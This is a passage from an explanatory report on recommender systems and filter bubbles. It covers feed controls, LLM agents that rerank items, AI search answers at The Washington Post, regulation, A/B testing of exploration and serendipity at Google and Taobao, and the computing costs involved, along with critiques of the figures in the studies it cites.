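| Meta, "Hidden Words" | A list of words or emojis | Hides suggested posts that contain them |
| Meta, snooze | A single choice | Stops suggested posts for 30 days |

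The word filter is the strictest way to remove a subject, but it matches words rather than meanings. A filter for "football" would miss a clip captioned "What a goal!" and could hide a local history post about an old football ground.

### Do people use them, and do feeds change?

Meta and TikTok don't appear to have published how many people use these controls. In Social Media Today's *Instagram rolls out algorithm control option to all English speaking users*, a trade journalist offers the plausible opinion that most people won't use them, because they have ignored earlier privacy and security settings.

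The evidence that feeds change when people state their preferences is anecdotal. In Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, the reporter edited some topics and was surprised by how quickly Reels seemed to adjust, although Instagram labelled a skiing clip as snowboarding. One person's impression over a short period can't show whether the change lasted or whether the feed became more varied.

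To find out, a platform could show a prominent invitation to a random half of its users and compare the two halves. If few people used the control, any effect would be hard to detect. For example, if the invitation persuaded 2% of people to use it, and each of them gained five topics, the average for the invited half would rise by only 0.1 topics.

### Agents that reorder the platform's list

A platform that earns money from engagement has little reason to give users' requests much weight. Some researchers therefore propose software that belongs to the user and sits between the user and the platform. Xu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *InstructAgent*, a system also known as iAgent, use a language model in this role:

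1. The platform sends a ranked list of items, and the user writes a request.
2. The language model works out what knowledge the request calls for, and can search outside sources for it.
3. It reorders the list using the request, that knowledge, the item descriptions and the user's history.
4. The program compares the new list with the original. If the model has dropped or invented an item, it has to try again.

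A second version adds a memory. The model predicts which of two items the user chose, is given the right answer and any review the user wrote, and uses them to revise a written profile. Other users' behaviour never enters the profile, so heavy users can't distort it.

Xu and colleagues tested both versions on lists of ten items: the user's real choice and nine random ones. The table shows how often each method put the real choice first, which would happen 10% of the time by chance.

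| Dataset | SASRec, which sees no request | Best existing method | Agent | Agent with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 11.1% | 30.7% | 31.9% | 35.1% |
| Amazon films and TV | 34.5% | 35.0% | 38.2% | 46.4% |
| Goodreads | 18.5% | 21.6% | 23.6% | 31.0% |
| Yelp | 12.6% | 33.1% | 37.4% | 39.2% |

The memory clearly helps, but no real user wrote the requests. GPT-4o-mini generated each one from the user's review of the item that the agent then had to find. The researchers removed many of the requests that revealed the item, but the rest still contain information a person could not have known before trying it.

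Xu and colleagues also conclude that their agent reduces echo chambers. To test this, they inserted irrelevant "advertisements", such as films in a list of books, and measured how well each method pushed them down. On one of these measures for books, the agent with memory scored 77%, compared with 70% for the best competing method. They also used accuracy scores that adjust for an item's popularity. Neither type of score measures whether a user sees more topics. Like other reordering methods, the agent can't add variety to a list in which every item is about football.

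*AgentRecommender* (Sato, 2026) goes further and has a language model agent build the whole recommender for the user, using its own knowledge and what it can find out. This could remove the dependence on the platform's list, but the problems with asking a language model for recommendations directly would probably return.

### Editing the record of a user's tastes

Another approach changes the information the language model gets about the user. In *Avoiding Over-Personalization with Rule-Guided Knowledge Graph Adaptation for LLM Recommendations*, Spadea and Seneviratne (2025) store each person's tastes in a knowledge graph, a set of linked facts such as "this user rated margherita pizza 5" and "margherita pizza contains tomato". The user keeps the graph and can inspect it.

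Their program looks for pairs of features that have become too closely linked, such as Italian food and tomato. It calculates

bias = sum over Italian dishes with tomato of (rating − 2.5) / (2.5 × number of Italian dishes)

where 2.5 is the middle of the rating scale. Suppose a user has rated ten Italian dishes, six of them with tomato, and gave five of those six a 5 and the other a 4. The bias is (5 × 2.5 + 1.5)/25, or 0.56. This is above the suggested threshold of 0.5, so the program edits the graph before the language model sees it. It has three ways of doing so:

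- A soft edit lowers the ratings but keeps their order, so a 5 becomes a 2 and a 4 becomes a 1.
- A hard edit gives all these dishes a 0.
- Removal deletes them from the graph.

The program can edit all of the affected dishes or only some. The personalised versions learn what proportion to edit for each user, editing more dishes when the model keeps suggesting tomato and fewer when the model stops suggesting Italian food.

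The test used recipe ratings from 20 Food.com users and 200 queries in total. A good answer to "suggest an Italian dish" would be an Italian dish without tomato.

| Method | Italian, no tomato | Italian with tomato | Not Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 25.2% | 25.8% | 49.0% |
| Soft edit, personalised | 32.4% | 21.6% | 46.0% |
| Removal, same setting for everyone | 32.8% | 22.0% | 45.2% |
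| Written instruction to avoid the pair | 19.3% | 18.6% | 62.1% |

Spadea and Seneviratne call the personalised soft edit the best overall, but removal with a single setting did slightly better on two of the three outcomes. They also seem not to have counted every answer, because their percentages match 45 good answers out of 139 for the soft edit, 58 out of 177 for removal and 38 out of 151 with no editing. With those counts, the soft edit's advantage over no editing could easily be due to chance.

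The written instruction did worst, but this may not count against controls like Facebook's, because the language model had only 0.6 billion parameters and gave a non-Italian dish about half the time even without the instruction. A much larger model would probably follow a written request better. The widening is also modest, since someone who moves from pizza to pesto is still eating Italian food.

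### AI answers at The Washington Post

A search box also lets people make requests in their own words, and a large experiment has measured what people read after using one. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses a test with 37,561 readers that The Washington Post ran on its website from 1 October to 7 November 2024. The newspaper assigned readers to a group the first time they searched the site. The 26,639 readers in the control group saw an ordinary list of results. The other 10,922 saw the same kind of list with an AI answer above it. A language model wrote the answer from articles in the newspaper's archive and linked to up to five of them.

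The researchers sorted the archive into 58 topics and let each article belong partly to several. An opened article counts as one unit of information, divided among its topics. An AI answer also counts as one unit as soon as it appears on screen, divided according to the average topic mix of the articles it cites. "Widely read topics" are the 14 that reached the most readers in the control group.

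| Outcome | Control | AI group, articles and answers | AI group, articles only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units of information per reader | 1.36 | 2.48 | 1.44 |
| Units on widely read topics per reader | 0.68 | 1.14 | 0.69 |
| Readers reached by a widely read topic | 36.9% | 55.4% | 35.1% |
| Equally used topics per reader | 4.58 | 5.55 | 4.61 |
| Share of a reader's information on the ten most popular topics | 40.7% | 36.7% | 38.1% |
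| Equally used topics across all readers | 44.4 | 46.4 | 45.3 |

The fourth and fifth rows cover only readers with at least two articles or answers.

Readers had more in common and also spread their attention more widely, which was possible because the total information per reader grew. It rose by 69% on widely read topics and by 95% on all other topics, so the widely read topics' share fell from 50% to 46%.

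Most of this depends on counting an answer shown on the screen the same as an article someone chose to open. Answers account for 98% of the increase on widely read topics. They are also short, and added an average of 126 words per reader to about 1,800 words of articles. Measured in words, consumption rose by 14% instead of 82%. When Lee and colleagues repeated the analysis counting each answer as half an article, the main effects shrank but did not disappear.

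The researchers' measure also makes answers look varied. An answer that cites five articles on five different topics counts as covering all five, while opening any one of those articles counts as covering one topic. The researchers compared readers over two randomly chosen items each to rule out the effect of how many items they read, but this doesn't remove the advantage answers get from averaging across the articles they cite. When the researchers estimated topics from the text of the answers instead, the increase in variety was larger, though a topic model may be less certain about short texts.

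The increase in similarity between readers needs the same kind of correction. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between two readers' topics rose from 0.026 to 0.068. But any pair that included a reader with no measured consumption scored zero, and 40% of the control group had none, compared with 11% of the AI group. Without those pairs, similarity rose from about 0.070 to 0.086, or roughly a fifth.

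The results for opened articles are more convincing because they reflect what people chose to read. In the AI group, the share of article reading that went to the ten most popular topics was 2.6 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 3.9). But each reader's articles covered no more topics than before.

Readers in the AI group searched 29% more often and opened about 5% more articles overall. After a search, they were less likely to open an ordinary result (32% vs. 53%) and more likely to search again (22% vs. 10%). Lee and colleagues could not explain the shift to less popular topics. Readers did not ask about less popular topics, and the cited articles were no less mainstream than the ordinary results for the same query, although the data for this comparison covered only a minority of searches.

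The random assignment has some weaknesses. The newspaper did not disclose its assignment code or the intended split, and the share of readers who got AI answers varied from day to day. The groups also differed slightly before their first search, but adjusting for these differences and for the week readers entered the test barely changed the estimates. The US presidential election fell in the last week of the test, when political news was unusually prominent. Excluding political topics reduced the fall in the top-ten share (counting articles and answers) from 4.0 points to as little as 1.8, but the fall remained statistically significant.

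### Wider topics, one-sided questions

An earlier result seems to suggest the opposite. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) compared conversational search, in which people question a language model, with ordinary web search. People using conversational search asked more questions that favoured the view they already held. A language model that shared their opinion made this bias stronger.

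The two studies measured different things. "Why does rent control fail?" and "How does rent control help tenants?" would count as the same topic in the Post's data, whereas Sharma's team looked at the difference between such questions. A reader could therefore cover more topics and still read only one side of each. Lee and colleagues did not measure viewpoint, and they acknowledge that a summary may favour particular accounts or obscure disagreement.

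The settings also differ. The Post's answers drew only on its own journalism and sat above a list of articles, so readers could easily go on to something else. In a conversation, each question tends to build on the last answer, so a slanted first question has more influence. Written feed controls could have the same weakness, because someone who requests "videos on why rent control fails" is choosing a topic and a side at once.

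### What the law requires

European law gives users a choice of feeds but doesn't require any of them to be varied. Trattner summarises the two main provisions of the EU's Digital Services Act. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and how users can influence them. Article 38 requires platforms and search engines designated as very large to also offer a version of each recommender that works without profiling. Neither article creates a general right to reset a feed. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend permanent resets and feedback with lasting effects, but the guidelines are voluntary.

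A feed without profiling can still be narrow. It might show everyone the same limited set of popular items, or it might be chronological, which did not change the balance between like-minded and opposing sources in Meta's election experiment.

China's rules on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, also give users a choice. Under Article 17, providers must offer an option that does not target personal characteristics, or an easy way to switch recommendations off. They must also let users select or delete the personal tags that the system uses. In November 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies began a campaign in which they told platforms to prevent "information cocoons" by making their recommendations more varied. Because this duty falls on platforms, it can also help people who never open the settings, but regulators need a way to measure whether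 a feed has become more varied.

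## Weighing variety against accuracy, revenue and computing cost

When a company makes its feed more varied, scores in offline tests tend to fall and users may buy or watch less. Doing this with a language model requires expensive chips. The company also has to decide what counts as a gain, and the measures that are easiest to collect often reflect its own interests more than its users'.

### Why stored clicks undervalue new interests

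Engineers usually compare recommenders offline first, using stored clicks. This kind of test gives no credit for recommending items that nobody saw, and too little for items that few people saw. Suppose 100 football fans use a video app. Fifty of them would click on a new football video if they saw it, and 60 would click on a pottery video. The app shows the football video to 80 fans chosen at random, and the pottery video to five. Engineers then use the log to test two recommenders, one that picks the football video for everyone and one that picks the pottery video.

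| | Football recommender | Pottery recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Fans who would click | 50 | 60 |
| Fans who saw the video | 80 | 5 |
| Clicks in the log | 40 | 3 |
| Offline score | 40% | 3% |

The pottery recommender would please more people, but its score is less than a tenth of the other's. Dividing the clicks by the number of fans who saw each video gives the true rates, 60% for pottery and 50% for the other video. But with only five viewers, the pottery rate has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, so the engineers still couldn't tell which recommender was better. The correction also fails if the app picked the five fans most likely to enjoy pottery, or if it showed the video to no one.

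### A recommender that scored worse and did better

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, report a mismatch of this kind on a Google platform with billions of users. Their recommender picks hundreds of candidates from 10 million items and learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards it when users enjoy what it picked. They tried three changes:

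- The first pushed the recommender to spread its choices more evenly over all items, either weakly or more strongly.
- The second multiplied the reward by four when a user enjoyed an item on a topic they had not touched in the past seven days.
- The third kept that bonus and also marked such discoveries in the user's history, so that the recommender could follow them up.

In the table, topic variety is the chance that two recommended items are on different topics. Serendipity is the share of recommended items that were on a topic new to the user and that the user enjoyed, according to the log.

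| Version | Accuracy | Topic variety | Serendipity | User enjoyment in live test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.070 | 0.784 | 0.037 | Baseline |
| Weak spreading | 0.064 | 0.817 | 0.038 | No significant gain |
| Stronger spreading | 0.053 | 0.861 | 0.033 | No gain, some measures slightly worse |
| Bonus for new topics | 0.063 | 0.860 | 0.044 | Significant gain |
| Bonus and marking | 0.063 | 0.859 | 0.046 | Further significant gain |

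The bonus cut offline accuracy by a tenth (the paper's stated 13.7% doesn't match its own figures), but users enjoyed the platform more. An engineer who chose by offline accuracy would have rejected the bonus.

Chen and colleagues conclude that serendipity, but not variety alone, improves users' experience. The comparison supports this, but not conclusively, because no version of spreading matched the bonus on both variety and accuracy. Stronger spreading matched it on variety but was less accurate, and weak spreading matched it on accuracy but had less variety. The researchers also don't define their measure of enjoyment.

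Over six weeks, users who received the bonus engaged with more topics each week than the control group, and the gap widened. They also came back on more days, which may partly explain the widening gap. In the test of marking, more users went from casual use (active on one to four days out of 14) to regular use. But this is thin evidence about long-term habits, because that test had run for only two weeks and its control group already had the bonus.

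### What a sound live test needs

A live test should withhold the change from a random group of users for several months, because in the first weeks people may click on unfamiliar items out of curiosity. Engineers should choose the measures before the test starts. They could measure variety by the entropy of the topics that appeared on each user's screen, compared over equal numbers of impressions, and by clicks on topics new to the user. They could measure business results by purchases or watch time.

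They should also decide in advance how large a loss they would accept. With a limit of 0.5% of purchases, the change passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the change in purchases lies above −0.5%. An interval from −0.3% to +0.1% passes, but one from −0.9% to +0.4% doesn't, although neither result differs significantly from zero. Without such a limit, a company could run a small test, find no significant loss, and wrongly conclude that the change caused none.

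The number of users needed depends on the size of the effect:

users per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / effect)²

Google's written profiles raised watch time by 0.04%. If the standard deviation of watch time between users equals the average, it is 2,500 times the size of that effect. A test with a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the effect would then need about 98 million people in each group. An effect of 1% would need only 157,000 per group.

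Engineers can reduce these numbers by adjusting for how much each person watched before the test. If past and present watch time correlate at 0.9, the adjustment removes 81% of the variance, and 19 million people per group are enough. Purchases usually vary more between people than watch time does, so tests that measure purchases need larger groups. Very few companies could detect an effect of a few hundredths of a percent, and academic researchers could not do so without a platform's help.

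### When the control group shares the benefit

Even very large A/B tests can underestimate the value of exploration. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Bi, Chi and colleagues, 2023) notes that ordinary A/B tests often find no effect on engagement, or a negative one, because they miss the long-term benefits.

One reason is that both groups usually share a catalogue and a recommender. Suppose exploration lowers engagement by 1% among the users who see it, but the recommender learns enough from it to raise everyone's engagement by 2%. The exploring group gains 1% and the control group gains 2%, so the test shows a loss of about 1%, even though launching the change for everyone would raise engagement by 1%. Mahajan and colleagues found the same two opposing effects in a test on Facebook Watch.

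Bi and colleagues therefore divide the users and also the items or the training data between the groups. If each group has its own random part of the catalogue, a video that one group discovers can't spread to the other. But everyone in the test then chooses from a smaller catalogue than usual, so the effect may differ at full scale.

With these designs, they found that exploration increases the number of items that find an audience. To link this to users' experience, they removed part of the catalogue in a four-week test. They also report that a gain in satisfaction kept growing over three months, so a test of a few weeks would have underestimated it. This is good evidence that exploration is worth more than it first appears, but weaker evidence about filter bubbles, because a platform could find audiences for many more football videos while each fan still sees only football.

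### Taobao's two tests

Taobao tested SERAL, its system for suggesting unexpected products, once for two weeks and once for four months. Both tests used the looser rule for serendipity, which also counts products from unfamiliar brands or sellers. "Heavy browsers" are users who scroll past more than 200 items.

| | Two-week test | Four-month test |
|---|---|---|
| Control group's feed | Already widened using profiles and trending topics | No widening |
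| Change tested | SerenGPT's suggestions | SerenGPT, profiles and related methods |
| Serendipitous share of items shown | 18.33% to 24.03% | +17.36 points |
| Clicks on serendipitous items | +29.56% | +819.9% |
| Purchases of serendipitous items | +27.60% | +969.6% |
| Click-through rate, all items | −0.01 points | +0.05 points |
| Purchases, all items | −0.71% | +0.98% |
| Number of heavy browsers | +0.14% | +3.04% |

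Shoppers in the two-week test remained interested in unfamiliar products when they were shown more of them. The serendipitous share of the feed rose by 31%, and clicks on those items rose by almost 30%. If the total number of items shown stayed the same, each serendipitous item drew only about 1% fewer clicks than before.

The effect on total purchases is less clear. Xi and colleagues call the effect on overall results "relatively minor", but they give no confidence interval for the 0.71% fall and mention no limit set in advance for an acceptable fall. The change would fail a limit of 0.5%, and would pass a limit of 1% only if the margin of error were below 0.29 percentage points. They also describe this measure as revenue, although they define it as the number of purchases. If shoppers bought a cheap novelty instead of an expensive regular item, revenue would fall but the number of purchases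 would not.

The two tests don't establish that an early loss became a gain as shoppers got used to a wider feed, because the control groups differed and the longer test covered several changes at once. Suppose the older methods permanently raise purchases by 1.70% and SerenGPT permanently lowers them by 0.71%. The combined effect is a 0.98% increase (1.0170 × 0.9929 ≈ 1.0098), which matches the four-month result even though SerenGPT's effect never changed. Taobao could check whether SerenGPT's effect changes over time by running three groups for four months: one with no widening, one with only the older methods, and one with both the older methods and SerenGPT.

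The four-month test is still valuable because few companies have published such a long comparison with a feed that wasn't widened. In the test, the changes together did not reduce purchases and may have increased them. If the control group shared a recommender with everyone else, it may also have benefited from what the recommender learned from the widened feeds. The true gain would then be larger than 0.98%.

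### The computing cost

Language models run on graphics processors, or GPUs. Taobao divides its daily visitors into 100 equal groups of several million people each, and Xi and colleagues report the GPU time needed for one group. The rest of the table follows from those figures.

| | Profiles | Suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 7 billion parameters | 0.5 billion parameters |
| GPU hours per hundredth of daily visitors | 480 | 2,400 |
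| GPU hours for all daily visitors | 48,000 | 240,000 |
| How often the system repeats the work | Every 15 days | Every 24 hours |
| Average GPU hours per day | 3,200 | 240,000 |
| GPUs running without a break | 133 | 10,000 |

These totals assume that Taobao serves every group and that each daily visitor gets new suggestions once a day. They also assume that the system writes profiles only for as many people as visit on one day. More people visit over 15 days, so the real total for profiles is probably higher. The totals leave out training, labelling by larger models, and the search for products that match each suggestion.

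The smaller model uses almost all of the GPU time. It takes five times as many GPU hours per round as the profile model, possibly because it writes many titles for each user, and it runs 15 times as often. The two models use different types of GPU, so their hours are not strictly comparable.

If a GPU costs $1 an hour and each group contains 3 million people, the suggestions cost $240,000 a day, or about 0.08 cents per visitor. A 1% rise in the feed's revenue would cover this if the feed earned at least eight cents per visitor per day. That threshold is proportional to the GPU price.

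In another two-week test, Xi and colleagues compared refreshing the suggestions every 6, 12 and 24 hours. More frequent updates increased clicks on serendipitous items but hardly changed heavy browsing. They also used more computing power and could overload the system, leaving some users with no suggestions. Even refreshing every 24 hours significantly increased serendipity.

Google's first design avoids most of this computation because it uses a single table of topic pairs, which takes the same amount of computing regardless of the number of users. Taobao uses more computing to base suggestions on each person's own history, but nobody has published a test of how much that personal detail adds.

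### When accurate predictions lead to boredom

Some benefits of variety may take years to appear. Knight's *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* summarises an economic model published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026. The model assumes that people enjoy a style of music more as they get to know it, but eventually tire of it. A recommender that maximises short-term engagement can therefore drop a new style before listeners learn to like it, and keep playing an old one after they start to tire of it.

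Suppose a listener rates a familiar genre 7 out of 10, and the rating falls by half a point with each month of heavy play. An unfamiliar genre starts at 3 and gains a point a month until it reaches 8. After three months, the familiar genre's monthly ratings add up to 19.5 and the new one's to 12, so a three-month test would favour the familiar genre. But the listener enjoys the new genre more from the fourth month, and its total is higher from the seventh.

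Knight adds a second problem, which longer tests alone would not solve. A platform may treat engagement as a fixed fact about a song, even though its own past recommendations helped produce that engagement. If the platform predicts that listeners will ignore the new genre, it stops playing it and never gathers evidence that could prove the prediction wrong. Its predictions about the music it plays can be very accurate while listeners grow less satisfied. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium.

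In Knight's model, a moderate amount of prediction error can make listeners better off, because mistakes give them a break from overplayed music and let unfamiliar music build an audience, but too much error makes them worse off. A little noise brought no benefit in simulations by Jiang and colleagues and by Feng and colleagues. Their results don't directly contradict Knight's, since neither study modelled a taste that grows with familiarity and then fades.

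Random errors are also an inefficient way to build a taste. If people need to hear a genre several times before they like it, a platform would do better to pick one promising genre and play it repeatedly than to scatter single songs from a hundred genres. Salvador (2026), in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored*, points out that a platform can add variety deliberately instead of relying on mistakes. She also stresses that Knight's paper contains no data on subscribers to any streaming service. It explains how accuracy could reduce satisfaction but doesn't show that this is happening. One test the paper proposes is to compare playlists made by algorithms with playlists made by people and track how listeners respond over time.

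### Who benefits from more browsing

Xi and colleagues interpret the 3.04% rise in heavy browsing as a sign of a better experience. However, someone who scrolls past 200 products may be enjoying the variety or failing to find what they want, and even a perfectly designed test cannot distinguish the two by measuring browsing alone.

In another Taobao test, SerenGPT predicted searches instead of product titles. Clicks on serendipitous items rose by 18.69% and purchases of them by 30.20%, but the number of heavy browsers fell by 1.08%. That drop could mean that the feed got worse and shoppers enjoyed it less, or that it got better and they stopped sooner because they had found something they liked. The published figures fit both explanations.

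Companies often rely on such measures. *What Are We Optimizing For?* (2024) notes that industry judges the value of recommendations to users mainly by engagement, long-term satisfaction and privacy, alongside accuracy and income. *Practitioners Versus Users* (2022) found that people who build recommenders depend heavily on numbers, and recommends regular user studies to find problems that the numbers miss. Each of the common measures can rise without any benefit to the user:

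| Measure | Main beneficiary | How it could rise without helping the user |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Platform and sellers | People buy on impulse and regret it |
| Watch time or heavy browsing | Platform and advertisers | People scroll out of habit or can't find what they want |
| Days on which people return | Platform, and users if visits are worthwhile | Notifications draw people back |
| Clicks on new topics | Users, if they like what they find | A misleading thumbnail arouses curiosity |
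| Satisfaction in a survey | Users | Dissatisfied people don't answer |

Surveys come closest to measuring what users think, and they can include people whose behaviour reveals little. Higley and colleagues, who run the POPROX news service, point out that many subscribers read only the headlines in a newsletter. A log would record no clicks from these subscribers, even if they were happy with the selection. POPROX sends a short weekly survey, but very few subscribers have responded so far.

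A low response rate is less of a problem in a randomised test than in an ordinary poll. If satisfied people are more likely to answer, both groups will look more satisfied than they are, but the difference between them may still be informative. This doesn't hold if the change itself affects who answers, for example by driving away the people who dislike it. Higley and colleagues also found little or no published research on how long a change to a recommender takes to affect users' experience, or how long the effect lasts after the change ends. Survey designers therefore have little guidance on when to survey users.

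Another option is to check whether people keep up a new interest. Salvador reports that a podcast recommender at Spotify, built on a language model, increased the discovery of new shows by up to 14.3%. But a listener may drop a new show after one episode. Spotify's researchers have separately tested ways to predict whether a listener will still be following a new podcast two months later. Continued listening is also engagement, though, and the recommender can inflate it by promoting the show again. A stricter measure would count only the people who later return to the new interest through their own searches, and compare that number with the number in a group that never received the suggestion.
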